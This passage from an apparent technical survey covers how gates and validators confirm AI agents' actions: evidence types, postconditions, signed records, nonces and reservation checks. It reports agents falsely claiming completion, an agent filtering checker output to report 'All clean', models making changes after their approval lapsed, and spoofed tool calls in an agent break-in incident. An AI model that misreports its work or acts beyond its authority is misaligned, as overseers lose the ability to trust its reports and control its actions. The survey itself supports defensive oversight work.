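The fresh session helped because the agent tended not to test subtle behaviour that it had coded correctly. For example, the service had to recognize a repeated payment request even if the customer had since logged in again. The agent's tests missed a fault in this behaviour, and a similar fault elsewhere, all ten times they could have caught one. The same model in a fresh session caught six of the ten.

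Changing to another company's model added nothing, but this is weak evidence against using different models. Sion and April tried only one pair, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the job. The advantage of a fresh session is better supported, because they had registered that prediction before the main experiment. Even so, the fresh session and the agent's own tests gave different results on only 12 of the 46 faults. The experiment didn't vary managerial or incentive independence.

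It also showed that an independent validator can block correct work. All 15 programs the agent delivered were correct, yet a gate using the fresh session's tests would have blocked 14 of them. Most of the blocks came from Sion and April's test software, which ran some of the tests incorrectly. After they fixed this, the gate would still have blocked eight. Only 0.7% of the validator's tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. The agent helped expose the fault in the test software by disputing the failures it was shown. This supports letting an agent contest a finding, provided that it cannot overrule one.

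Other research suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judging model, and saw the same pattern with a second vendor.

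There is some evidence, however, that different models make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as validators and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Those figures could still include a good deal of shared error. If two validators each err independently on 20% of cases, both will err on 4% of cases and at least one will err on 36%, an overlap of 11%. In code review, *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both and by 37% to 46% when different models did them, so a different model does seem to notice some different things.

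A gate that requires two validators to agree lets through more failures when the validators share more errors. If each validator passes 10% of the 500 failed migrations in the earlier illustration and their errors are independent, only five failures get past both. If the second validator instead misses half of the failures that the first one misses, 25 get past both.

Models are also poor at noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions in written reasoning were harder for models to detect than contradictions or fabrications. With a generic prompt, a model detected 31% of omissions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%, with the same false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound examples. The validator's prompt therefore has a large effect on what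 it catches, which is a good reason not to let the agent write it.

A person can judge questions that neither code nor a model can settle, such as whether the user meant to authorize a deletion or whether the deletion is fair to customers. Human reviewers don't have the model's training, but they can easily end up relying on the same evidence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a reviewer may receive only a compressed summary written by the agent. A reviewer who reads "all records copied" has no better basis for a decision than the agent had. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* also found omissions the hardest flaws to spot, and the 97% approval rate for a coding agent's prompts shows how routine approval can become. Human review is best kept for the few decisions that need it, with reviewers given direct access to the affected system.

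### Letting fixed code compute the verdict

In Agent-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues combine the flexibility of language models with the predictability of fixed code. Six model roles decide what to check and gather the evidence, but none of them can award a pass. An ordinary program coordinates the roles and computes the verdict.

One role breaks the agent's work into separate claims. Another turns the task into a list of requirements, and a critic looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. For each requirement, one role proposes a check, another runs it and a third audits the result. The role that writes the requirements for the final outcome sees the task and some information about the starting state, but not the agent's work or its account of it, so the agent cannot reduce the goal to what it managed to do.

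The program combines the results by fixed rules:

- "Refuted" means that conclusive evidence shows that the work fails a mandatory requirement.
- "Verified" means that every requirement holds on conclusive evidence, and that at least one check examined the delivered result directly.
- "Supported" means that every requirement holds but some of the evidence is limited.
- "Partial" means that no mandatory requirement failed but some could not be settled, for example because a check could not run.
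- "Unverified" covers the rest, including crashed checks and cases where all the evidence comes from the record of the agent's own tool calls.

A gate built this way could open only on "verified", so a crash or a timeout could never open it. But the models still choose the requirements, the checks and the standard of evidence, so the program can apply its rules correctly to bad findings. The same model filled all six roles in the main experiment. Only prompt instructions limited which tools each role could use, although the roles that handled evidence ran in an isolated environment.

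For that experiment, Sun and colleagues took five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and asked the system to pick the best. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded in 30 of them. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which has a model score the attempts from their transcripts, succeeded in 24 with the same model and about 28 in its strongest published version. The lead over the best alternative is about two tasks. The scoring may also have helped, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. The experiment tested picking the best of five attempts, which differs from deciding whether to accept a single one.

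In two of the six misses, the system marked a failed attempt as verified because it had used the agent's own finished work as the standard of correctness. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the system checked the contents against the database the agent had repaired. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. Using a stronger model fixed some errors of this kind but not the database case, which suggests that the operator of such a gate should specify where the correct answer comes from rather than let the validator choose.

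Producing an attempt took about three minutes, and verifying it this thoroughly took tens of minutes. That delay might be acceptable before an irreversible deletion, but it would be hard to justify for every step of a routine task.

### How often published systems show an independent validator

Shi and DiFranzo looked for independent validators in 63 public documents about AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One person coded each document for various controls. A document counted as clearly showing an independent validator only if it gave evidence that the checker was separate from the component that acted, or that it used meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

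Only four of the 63 documents clearly met this standard. Another 36 partially met it, 20 were unclear, two showed that there was no independent validator, and the question did not apply to one. By contrast, 40 documents clearly described the tools through which the agent acted, and 37 the records of its actions. Many documents mentioned tests, critics or reviewers without explaining how these were separate from the agent.

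These figures do not measure how many working systems have an independent validator, since companies may not publish their controls and many of the papers were about something else. No second coder checked the classifications, and the line between "partial" and "clear" is a matter of judgement. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail to examine, so a general lack of detail does not fully explain the figures. They recommend that developers state who or what validates an action, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails.

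## Kinds of evidence that an effect occurred

Even a fully independent validator can judge an effect only from the evidence it receives. In the migration, that evidence may include the agent's report that it has deleted the 10,000 records, the database's success status for the command, and a query's count of the remaining rows. The value of each piece of evidence depends on how often it would look the same if the deletion had failed.

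The table lists seven kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | The agent claims success | Whether anything happened |
| The tool's acknowledgement | The service received the request and replied | Whether the whole effect followed |
| A read-back through the same service | The service now returns the expected state | Faults in the service itself |
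| A read-back by a separate route | Another path to the data gives the same answer | Errors that both paths share |
| A record signed by the affected system | That system issued the record and nobody has altered it | Whether the record is correct |
| A physical sensor | A measured quantity has the expected value | Measurement error, and anything the sensor does not cover |
| A person's inspection | Someone judged the result against its purpose | Whatever the person could not see or did not check |

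The order is only a guide. An image from a camera pointed at the wrong shelf is worse evidence than the result of a good database query, and many digital effects leave nothing for a sensor to measure.

### The agent's statement

Experiments with robots show that an agent's claim of success can be weak evidence that it succeeded. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms. The tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding the lightest of three coins with a balance, and fitting a graphics card into a computer. An attempt did not end when the agent reached the goal, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program scored the outcome from the simulator's logs, and the agent did not see the score.

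Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. False claims made up a smaller share of all completion claims (26.0% and 21.8%) because most attempts succeeded. Even so, a gate that opened only when the agent claimed success would have helped little. The published rates imply that Claude Code failed about 30% of the time, and the gate would have reduced the failure rate among the attempts it let through to 26%. For Codex, the rate would have fallen from about 28% to 22%.

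The agents usually had images that contradicted their claims. Whenever an agent moved an arm, the system sent back the latest picture from every camera. Bai and colleagues later showed the final images from 23 of the tasks to a judge model that had not taken part in the attempts. It recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model that had made the claims, so greater capability cannot explain the difference. This fits Sion and April's finding that a model catches more faults in a fresh session than in the session that did the work. However, to use such a judge in a gate, an operator would also need to know how often it rejects true claims.

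Coding agents often describe real work but exaggerate what it achieved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They selected cases in which a developer challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the session's record of commands, outputs and file changes, and two of them independently classified what had gone wrong.

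Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. The sample includes only claims that agents had already conceded, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and does not show how often agents overstate success in general. To measure how common unfaithful reports are, they separately sampled 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

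The overstatements took three main forms. In 110 cases, the agent claimed to have finished although a required part was missing. One agent, for example, had pushed its work to the wrong branch. In 71, the agent promised that the code would handle a situation it did not handle. In 56, the agent treated a real intermediate result as proof of something further (two claims fell under more than one heading). For example, one agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the program that would load it. The agent then told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

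Checking a report against the session's record can expose many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of error types. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers measured these rates against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

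A detector of this kind can find that the agent never tested the plugin in the real program, but it cannot determine whether the plugin starts, because the session's record contains no evidence of this. If a gate depends on the plugin starting, someone or something must therefore start the plugin.

### The tool's acknowledgement

When an agent calls a tool, the service usually replies with a status code or a short message. This reply is better evidence than the agent's own statement because the language model does not write it. That advantage disappears if the validator receives the reply through the agent. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check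 found a formatting error, because the program can print the same line alongside a list of errors. The broker should therefore send the complete reply straight to the validator.

Even a complete reply may not match what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its reply always reflects the actual change in the world. Many tools are not atomic. A service can return a success code after carrying out only part of a request, or it can complete a request whose reply never arrives.

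A more capable model cannot fully make up for this. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the reason in formal terms. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories, such as one in which a payment went through and one in which it did not. Let Γ(*h*) be what the agent can observe after history *h*, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of next actions that are safe and consistent with the task. The agent cannot be sure of acting correctly when:

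```
Γ(h) = Γ(h′)   and   A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅
```

The first condition means that the two histories look identical to the agent, and the second means that no action is right in both. Suppose the connection times out during the payment. If the payment went through, sending it again pays the bill twice; if it didn't, stopping leaves the bill unpaid. The agent can guess which history is more likely, but any rule it follows will be wrong in one of them. One solution is to let the agent or the validator observe the difference, for example through a query that returns the payment's current status.

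### Reading the state back

A read-back is a query about the state of the affected system after an action. The simplest kind goes through the service that carried out the action. After the sample deletion, for example, the validator can query the same database for the number of remaining customers. This catches cases in which the service accepted a command but carried out only part of it or none of it.

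A read-back through the same service can miss a fault that affects both writing and reading. Suppose a payment service multiplies every amount by 100 when it sends an order to the bank and divides by 100 when it displays the order. The service shows the correct amount, but the bank pays out 100 times too much. A service may also answer from a cache (a temporary copy of earlier data) that is out of date.

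A read-back by a separate route avoids the components that carried out the action. The validator could check the payment on the bank's statement, or check for an email in the recipient's mailbox instead of the sender's "Sent" folder. In the migration, the validator looks up the 10,000 customers through the company's ordinary software, which tests whether the new database works for the programs that depend on it.

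Two ways of checking an effect provide separate evidence only to the extent that they can fail for different reasons. Two dashboards that read the same cache will show the same number even when it is outdated, so their agreement adds no evidence. To find such overlaps, an operator can trace each answer back to where it is stored and note every component the two share, since a failure in any of them could make both answers wrong.

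Separate routes also have drawbacks. The validator needs another account, which someone has to secure. The two systems may update at different speeds, so they can disagree for a while even when nothing is wrong.

### Signed records

Sometimes the validator cannot query the affected system, for example because it belongs to another company. The system can instead issue a record with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The agent itself can deliver the record, because any change to the text would make the signature invalid. Unlike a read-back, the record also remains available if someone later asks why the gate opened.

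A signature does not make a record true. A faulty warehouse system that records a parcel as having left while it is still on the shelf will sign the false record. Even an accurate signed record may not show that the effect occurred. A bank's signed statement that it has accepted a payment order is only an acknowledgement, and an unsigned query result showing the money in the recipient's account would be better evidence that the payment arrived. An operator should therefore ask for a record of the effect itself, such as a completed transfer.

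### Sensors and inspections

When an agent moves a physical object, a sensor can measure the result without relying on the software that issued the command. For example, a flow meter can show whether a valve has opened, even if the control system reports only that it sent the signal.

Bai and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by adding checks after each attempt to grasp or place an object, using camera measurements and readings of the robot's own state. The checks matched 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels, with 97.3% agreement for grasps and 80.0% for placements. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would trust the placement check too much.

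Measurement error also limits what a sensor can establish. On the real robot, two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by as much as 1.5 cm, so they could not reliably confirm that an object was within 1 cm of its target. In the simulated T-shirt folding task, a 2 cm misalignment covered only about eight pixels in the main camera's image. Taking more pictures does not help if every picture has the same error. Bai and colleagues kept each depth error in their simulation fixed for a given viewpoint so that an agent could not average it out by looking again.

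Accurate readings of each step can still give the wrong answer about the task. The checks on grasping and placing did little to stop false claims. The published percentages imply that 16 of 60 attempts failed without the checks, and that 14 of those failures ended in a claim of completion. When the system reported failed actions to the agent, 13 of 16 failures ended in such a claim. When it also retried those actions automatically, 15 of 20 did. That is a smaller share (75%), but more attempts failed, so the number of false claims did not fall. These samples are too small to show that either version helped.

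The checks covered each grasp and placement, but success depended on the objects' final arrangement. In one trial on the real robot, Claude Code's program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and wrongly reported that it had finished. A gate for that task would need to measure the spacing, or release the pendulum that starts the chain and detect whether the last domino rings the bell.

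A person can often make this kind of judgement without a separate rule for every requirement. Bai and colleagues had a human operator judge whether each of 650 attempts on the real robot succeeded. People can also notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a scratch on the graphics card.

Inspection has to happen while the result is still visible, as at a hold point before concrete is poured. It is also less direct for digital effects, because a person who inspects a database sees only what a program displays. An outdated dashboard will mislead the inspector as easily as it would mislead the validator.

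### Writing a postcondition

Before the validator can use any of this evidence, someone has to decide what it should establish. A postcondition is a testable statement of what must be true after an action if the action worked. Mansoor and colleagues give an example in which an agent records an invoice. Their postcondition has three parts:

```
row exists
and row.invoice_id == action.invoice_id
and row.amount == action.amount
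```

A check for the first line alone would pass a row that has the wrong amount or belongs to another invoice. This can easily happen when a service creates the row and fails before filling in the rest.

The full version still omits the requirement in Mansoor and colleagues' task for a matching record with the status "RECORDED". Their postcondition for activating a customer requires an active status and an activation time, but it omits the task's requirement of exactly one welcome message. A customer who received two messages, or none, would still satisfy the formula.

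Another problem is where the expected values come from. In the formula, `action.amount` is the amount the agent asked the tool to record. If the invoice is for $150 and the agent enters $1,500, the row will match the request and the check will pass. The postcondition shows only that the tool recorded what the agent requested, so it can detect faults in the tool but not the agent's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the validator has to take the amount from the invoice.

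A good postcondition also states what must stay the same. For the sample deletion in the migration, it might be:

```
none of the 10,000 selected customers remains in the old table
and the old table still holds 990,000 customers
and every selected customer has a complete record in the new database
and the number of invoices has not changed
```

The first line describes the deletion itself, and the others cover what it must leave intact. The second line is reliable only if nobody can add customers in the meantime.

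Nobody can derive a list of postconditions from the tool's interface alone. As Mansoor and colleagues point out, postconditions contain knowledge about the task, so someone has to write them for each kind of action. For example, the interface of a function for deleting customers doesn't show that the company must keep their invoices.

Mansoor and colleagues' validator can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Only "true" should open a gate, just as only the positive verdict should among Li and colleagues' four. The validator also has to be read-only, so that repeating a check cannot change anything.

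The published procedure runs this check only when the tool's reply is ambiguous, and accepts a plain report of success. That is reasonable for its purpose, which is to decide whether to retry an action. It would be unsafe in a gate, because a tool that reported success after writing an incomplete row would never trigger the check. The validator should test the postcondition after every action that a later phase depends on, whatever the tool replies.

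Operators can test a postcondition before relying on it. Wang similarly tried each measure in his experiments on cases known to be good or bad. Otherwise, a count of zero errors might only have meant that the measure never detected anything. For the invoice check, an operator could create rows with a wrong amount, a missing status and a duplicate entry, and confirm that the validator rejects all three.

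### An experiment on checking postconditions

Wang, an independent researcher, also measured what happens when an agent can check postconditions. In his experiment, the tool sometimes reported success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. Each pair of runs used the same task, fault and model, but the agent had access to authoritative evidence of the actual state in only one of them. Wang scored the agent's final claim against the stored state.

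Across 144 matched pairs, the check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.38. This corresponds to 40 fewer incorrect claims in 144 runs. The benefit varied widely between the three models:

| Model | Reduction in the rate of incorrect claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the evidence because, even without it, the model was cautious enough to avoid the kind of false claim that the check would have corrected. Wang's records show that it received the evidence and could use it.

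A gate still needs the check when the agent is cautious. An agent that says it cannot confirm a payment has made no false claim, but the validator still needs to find out whether the payment went through before the gate can open.

In a smaller test, the tool completed only part of a request and overstated what it had done. The check improved the accuracy of final claims by 0.52 across 27 pairs. Wang treated this as a secondary result and left it out of his correction for testing several hypotheses.

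Wang injected the faults, mostly in artificial environments, so the results show how much a check helps when a tool's report is wrong, but not how often such reports are wrong in practice. The agents in this experiment interpreted the evidence themselves, whereas in staged authorization the validator does so. Bai and colleagues' results favour using the validator, since their agents often claimed success even after receiving images of their own failures.

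### Setting evidence requirements before the work starts

If the agent helps to choose the evidence after it has finished, it can choose whatever happens to be available. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system for machine-learning experiments that settles the requirements in advance. Each task begins with an evidence contract. A contract for training a model might require the following:

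```
run status:  FINISHED
metrics:     validation loss between 0 and 5
             at least 1 epoch completed
files:       model.pt, metrics.json, training.log
```

(Validation loss measures a model's errors on data held back from training, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.) The contract also needs a run identifier so that the system can find the run's records.

Before any code runs, an approval gate checks that the contract has every required field and that a computer can test each requirement. It rejects placeholders such as "TBD". Three AI agents must also approve the contract. After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow, which logs machine-learning experiments, to check that the run exists and has finished and that the listed files are present. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that the metrics fall within their ranges.

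Chen tested three versions of the system on eight tasks, running each task once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agents claimed success on all eight tasks and had the required evidence for none. Chen calls this a 100% hallucination rate. However, that version did not require agents to log their results, so the missing records do not prove that the work failed.

Chen reports a hallucination rate of 25% (two of eight tasks) with the verification gate alone. This figure is misleading, because the case descriptions show that the gate blocked both claims. In one, the contract listed eight metrics and the training program recorded only five. In the other, the contract contained a placeholder instead of a run identifier, and the agent had not logged one of the required outputs. The experiment therefore gives no example of a false claim that the verification gate missed and the approval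 gate would have stopped.

With both gates, the system verified seven tasks and blocked one before it started because its contract contained placeholders. Chen's results support earlier detection as the benefit. Before agents started work, the approval gate found contracts that could not succeed, and all eight tasks took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without gates. The sample is too small to tell us much about how often this would happen elsewhere. The approval gate may also block tasks that could have been completed, since the version without it completed and verified the blocked task.

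The evidence in the contract is also weaker than it looks because the agent's own program writes the log. Chen calls the logs tamper-resistant because an agent cannot obtain a valid run identifier without logging a run. However, the program could save an empty file as `model.pt`, and the verification gate would accept it because the gate checks only that the file exists. A stronger contract would require the validator to load the model and measure its loss on data the agent has not seen.

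Writing the requirements early does not help if the agent can later reduce them. When the approval gate rejected the contract with eight metrics, the system cut the list to the five that the training program already recorded, and the revised contract passed. That may have been sensible, but the same process could remove a requirement that matters. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum list that the agent can add to but not shorten.

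## Protecting evidence and binding it to one action

Evidence can be true and meet every requirement in its contract, yet still be used to authorize the wrong action. Suppose the validator in the migration restores the backup on Monday, finds that it works and signs a record of the result. On Thursday, the agent could present that record for a newer backup that nobody has tested. It could also use the record twice, or present it in a different customer's migration. Checking that the record is true would not catch any of these mistakes.

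*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a single-author design paper with no live test, gives similar examples from engineering. A correct test result may belong to the wrong version of the code, and a signed approval may refer to an earlier policy.

Agent products have made such mistakes with human approvals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in the single-author preprint *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. The coding tool Cursor, for example, showed users a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, another agent product, would run an approved script even if someone had since rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show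 how common these flaws are across agent products.

### Fields that bind a record to one action

The remedy is to put the details of the action into the record and have the gate compare them with the action it is about to allow. For the final deletion in the migration, the record might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Migration agent, run 14 | Another agent, or an earlier run, uses the record |
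| Exact action | Delete records 10,001 to 1,000,000 | The agent deletes other records or does something else |
| Target | Old customer table, version 812 | The agent deletes from another table, or from this one after it has changed |
| Policy version | Deletion policy 7 | The gate relies on a decision made under superseded rules |
| Time | Checked at 14:02, expires at 14:12 | The gate accepts an old result |
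| Single-use number | A long random number | The same record opens the gate twice |

Security engineers call the single-use number a nonce. The gate stores every nonce it has accepted and rejects repeats. An expiry time cannot replace the nonce, because the agent could reuse the record until it expired. It cannot replace the version number either, because the table might change a second after the check.

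The fields must also all come from the same approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second approval covers version 8, but its owner withdraws it. A gate that checks each field separately could combine the first approval, which is still in force, with the second's correct version number and allow a change that nobody currently approves. His remedy is to label every claim with its approval and accept only a complete set with one label. This fault appears only in cases he constructed.

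Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, a preprint, tested what happens when a gate lacks some of these bindings. Their system, WTB, controls the publication of work by agents. It ties each approval to the attempt that produced the work, the version of the material and the "generation" of the agent's permission. The generation changes whenever someone withdraws and restores the permission, so an approval from before the withdrawal does not become valid again. They ran the full system and several reduced versions through 120 scripted cases each:

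| Version of the gate | Unsafe effects in 120 cases |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Does not check which attempt produced the work | 12 |
| Allows an approval to be used again | 12 |
| Ignores the permission's generation | 6 |

Two other programs with the full set of checks also produced no unsafe effects, which suggests that the checks matter more than the software that runs them. Li, Xu and colleagues wrote the cases to trigger these faults, so the counts show what each check catches but not how often it would be needed.

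### Digests, signatures and append-only logs

Binding works only if the agent cannot change the fields afterwards. Most systems protect them with digests, signatures and logs.

A digest is a kind of checksum. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same digest, so a record can identify a long file with a few dozen characters. But an agent that can rewrite both the file and the record can change the file and record its new digest.

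A digital signature prevents an agent from passing off a forged or altered record as genuine, as long as the agent cannot get the secret key. But a copy of an unaltered record still passes the signature check, so the signed record also needs a nonce, a value that is accepted only once.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one in the next entry. Removing the latest entries is harder to detect. For example, if the validator first passed the backup and later found it corrupt, someone could remove the entries containing the second finding and leave a chain that looks intact. An outside party can detect this by keeping a copy of the newest digest.

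### From an agent's session to an accepted record

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe how these tools could work together when agents write software. Both work for JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and releasing software, and their preprint presents a design without reporting it in operation. In their main example, an agent adds a limit on how often customers can call an ordering service. The record goes through five steps:

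1. A separate program records the agent's session, including its prompts, tool calls and results. The agent's tools cannot reach the stored logs or the signing key.
2. The developer commits the change, which adds it to the code's history and gives it an identifier beginning with `bf02510`.
3. The recording program uploads the session logs to a registry and computes a SHA-256 digest of each one.
4. It creates and signs a statement about the commit. The statement contains the location and digest of every log, and names the models used, the person responsible and any reviewers.
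5. Before deployment, the gate fetches the statement and checks its type and signature. It recomputes the digests of the logs and compares the commit in the statement with the one it is about to deploy. It then applies the company's policy.

The gate must identify the commit being deployed without relying on the agent. Otherwise, the agent could name a harmless commit that passed every check while deploying a different one.

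A missing statement, an invalid signature or a log that does not match its digest blocks the deployment. GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds no evidence.

The design depends on the recording program capturing every session in which the agent works. If it misses one, the signed statement will be incomplete, and a reader can't tell this from the signature. Kainan and Hershman also cite a review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a good reason to record calls independently of the agent.

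The statement has a creation time but no standard field for an expiry time or a nonce, so it can support any number of deployments of the same commit. That may be acceptable for a record of where code came from, but permission to delete customer records would need both an expiry time and a nonce.

### The gap between check and use

Even when every field matches, the facts can change before the action happens. Suppose the gate approves the final deletion, a manager withdraws permission one second later, and the broker sends the command a second after that. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

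Checking again just before the deletion shortens the gap but does not close it. To close it, the system has to make the check and the deletion one atomic step, which happens completely or not at all and allows no relevant change in between. Koch recommends that this final check include the digests of the object and the policy, the current authority, the permitted scope and the approval's single-use status.

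A database that holds both the permission and the customer records can do this easily. It is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design for this case, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one exact change to one version of the target. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same transaction.

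He tested this with an approval service and a ticket service. Five models prepared the requests, and the approval then changed while the ticket stayed the same. All 15 runs of each combination had the same result:

| What happened to the approval | No check | Check of the ticket's version | Recheck of both services | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
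| Its owner withdrew it before the recheck | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Its owner withdrew it after the recheck | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Blocked |
| A new valid approval replaced it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row makes reservations look slightly better than they are. In those runs, the owner withdrew the approval before the approval service issued a reservation, so the service refused to issue one. If the owner withdraws the approval after a reservation is issued, the change can still go ahead until the reservation expires.

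A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but can block valid work. In one desktop test, 16 workers changing different targets at the same time used almost none of their 100-millisecond reservations in time, but nearly 99% of their one-second reservations. When all 16 tried to change the same target, only one succeeded, because its change made the other reservations out of date.

The final check is necessary even when the agent is careful. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the system prompt permitted a change only while its approval and conditions still held, and one of these then changed during the task. Without a notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. In 14 of each model's runs, its tools could have revealed the problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine. With a notice,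 the totals fell to one run for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A notice helps only if it arrives before the agent's last decision. Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In LangChain, a tool can run as soon as a person approves it, without giving the model another turn. The ordinary version carried out all 28 writes whose authority had lapsed, and the version with a final check refused all 28.

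Li, Xu and colleagues found that giving models better-organized evidence does not reliably prevent unsafe proposals. When they replaced raw records with a structured format, DeepSeek V4 Flash's unsafe proposals in eight unauthorized cases fell from eight to zero, but GPT-5.4 Nano's rose from one to six. The researchers then ran the saved proposals from the structured version through their gate, which blocked all six unsafe ones and carried out all 12 valid requests.

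They also changed permissions while real calls were in progress. The gate blocked publication after all 12 relevant changes and allowed it after all 12 unrelated ones. Like Santos-Grueiro's design, theirs depends on every protected effect going through the gate and on the services that supply the facts being trustworthy.

### AID-Guard and the limit of one effect

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026, preprint) describes a system that tracks a permission from the user's approval to the final outcome. In its example, the user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. A compromised agent might change the attachment just before sending. Or the email might go out but the reply get lost, and a replacement permission might then let the agent send it again.

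AID-Guard has three checkpoints:

- **H1** ties the evaluated request to one transaction. Trusted services establish who is asking and where the values came from, so the agent cannot supply these facts itself.
- **H2** reserves one use of the user's permission and issues one signed pass for the request. If the policy requires the user's confirmation, H2 uses that up in the same step.
- **H3** runs where the system keeps the email account's credentials. It checks the pass, the request and the current permission, and changes the pass from "issued" to "claimed" in one atomic step. If two copies arrive together, only one can be claimed.

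Each checkpoint repeats the checks that could have become outdated. After H3, AID-Guard sends the exact request whose digest it has recorded. If the permission depends on a record's current state, the service that holds it must refuse the request when the record's version has changed.

Tong and colleagues claim that each reservation produces at most one effect. If *E*(*r*) is the set of effects charged to reservation *r*, then:

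|*E*(*r*)| ≤ 1

If AID-Guard issues a replacement permission, the replacement takes over the same reservation and does not create a second one. (Deciding when a replacement is safe after a lost reply is a separate problem.) The claim depends on six conditions:

- Every route to a protected effect goes through AID-Guard.
- Nobody has compromised the programs, keys and records that control permissions.
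- The system interprets requests, the sources of their values and the policy correctly.
- The permission database applies changes in one consistent order and has a reliable clock.
- The outside service receives the exact approved request and enforces any required version.
- The service either records the permission's use and the effect in one transaction, or recognizes repeated requests and keeps their final results.

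The last condition excludes many services. When a service does not meet it and an outcome is unclear, AID-Guard leaves the reservation in use and does not retry. Tong and colleagues support the claim with a proof sketch and a search of a limited number of cases, which is weaker evidence than a full formal proof.

In tests of AID-Guard, changing 13 details of requests, credentials and records one at a time caused no unauthorized effects. All 210 trials with the test mode of Stripe, a payment service, ended as predicted. When the attacker fully controlled the agent's proposals, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

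AID-Guard blocked a lot of legitimate work when models chose the actions. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks with AID-Guard and 41 without it, while Qwen3 Max completed 25 with it and 42 without it. Tong and colleagues examined 38 failures that occurred only with AID-Guard. In 33, the model called a permitted function with arguments that differed from the approved ones. The approved arguments came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so a different but acceptable way of doing a task could fail.

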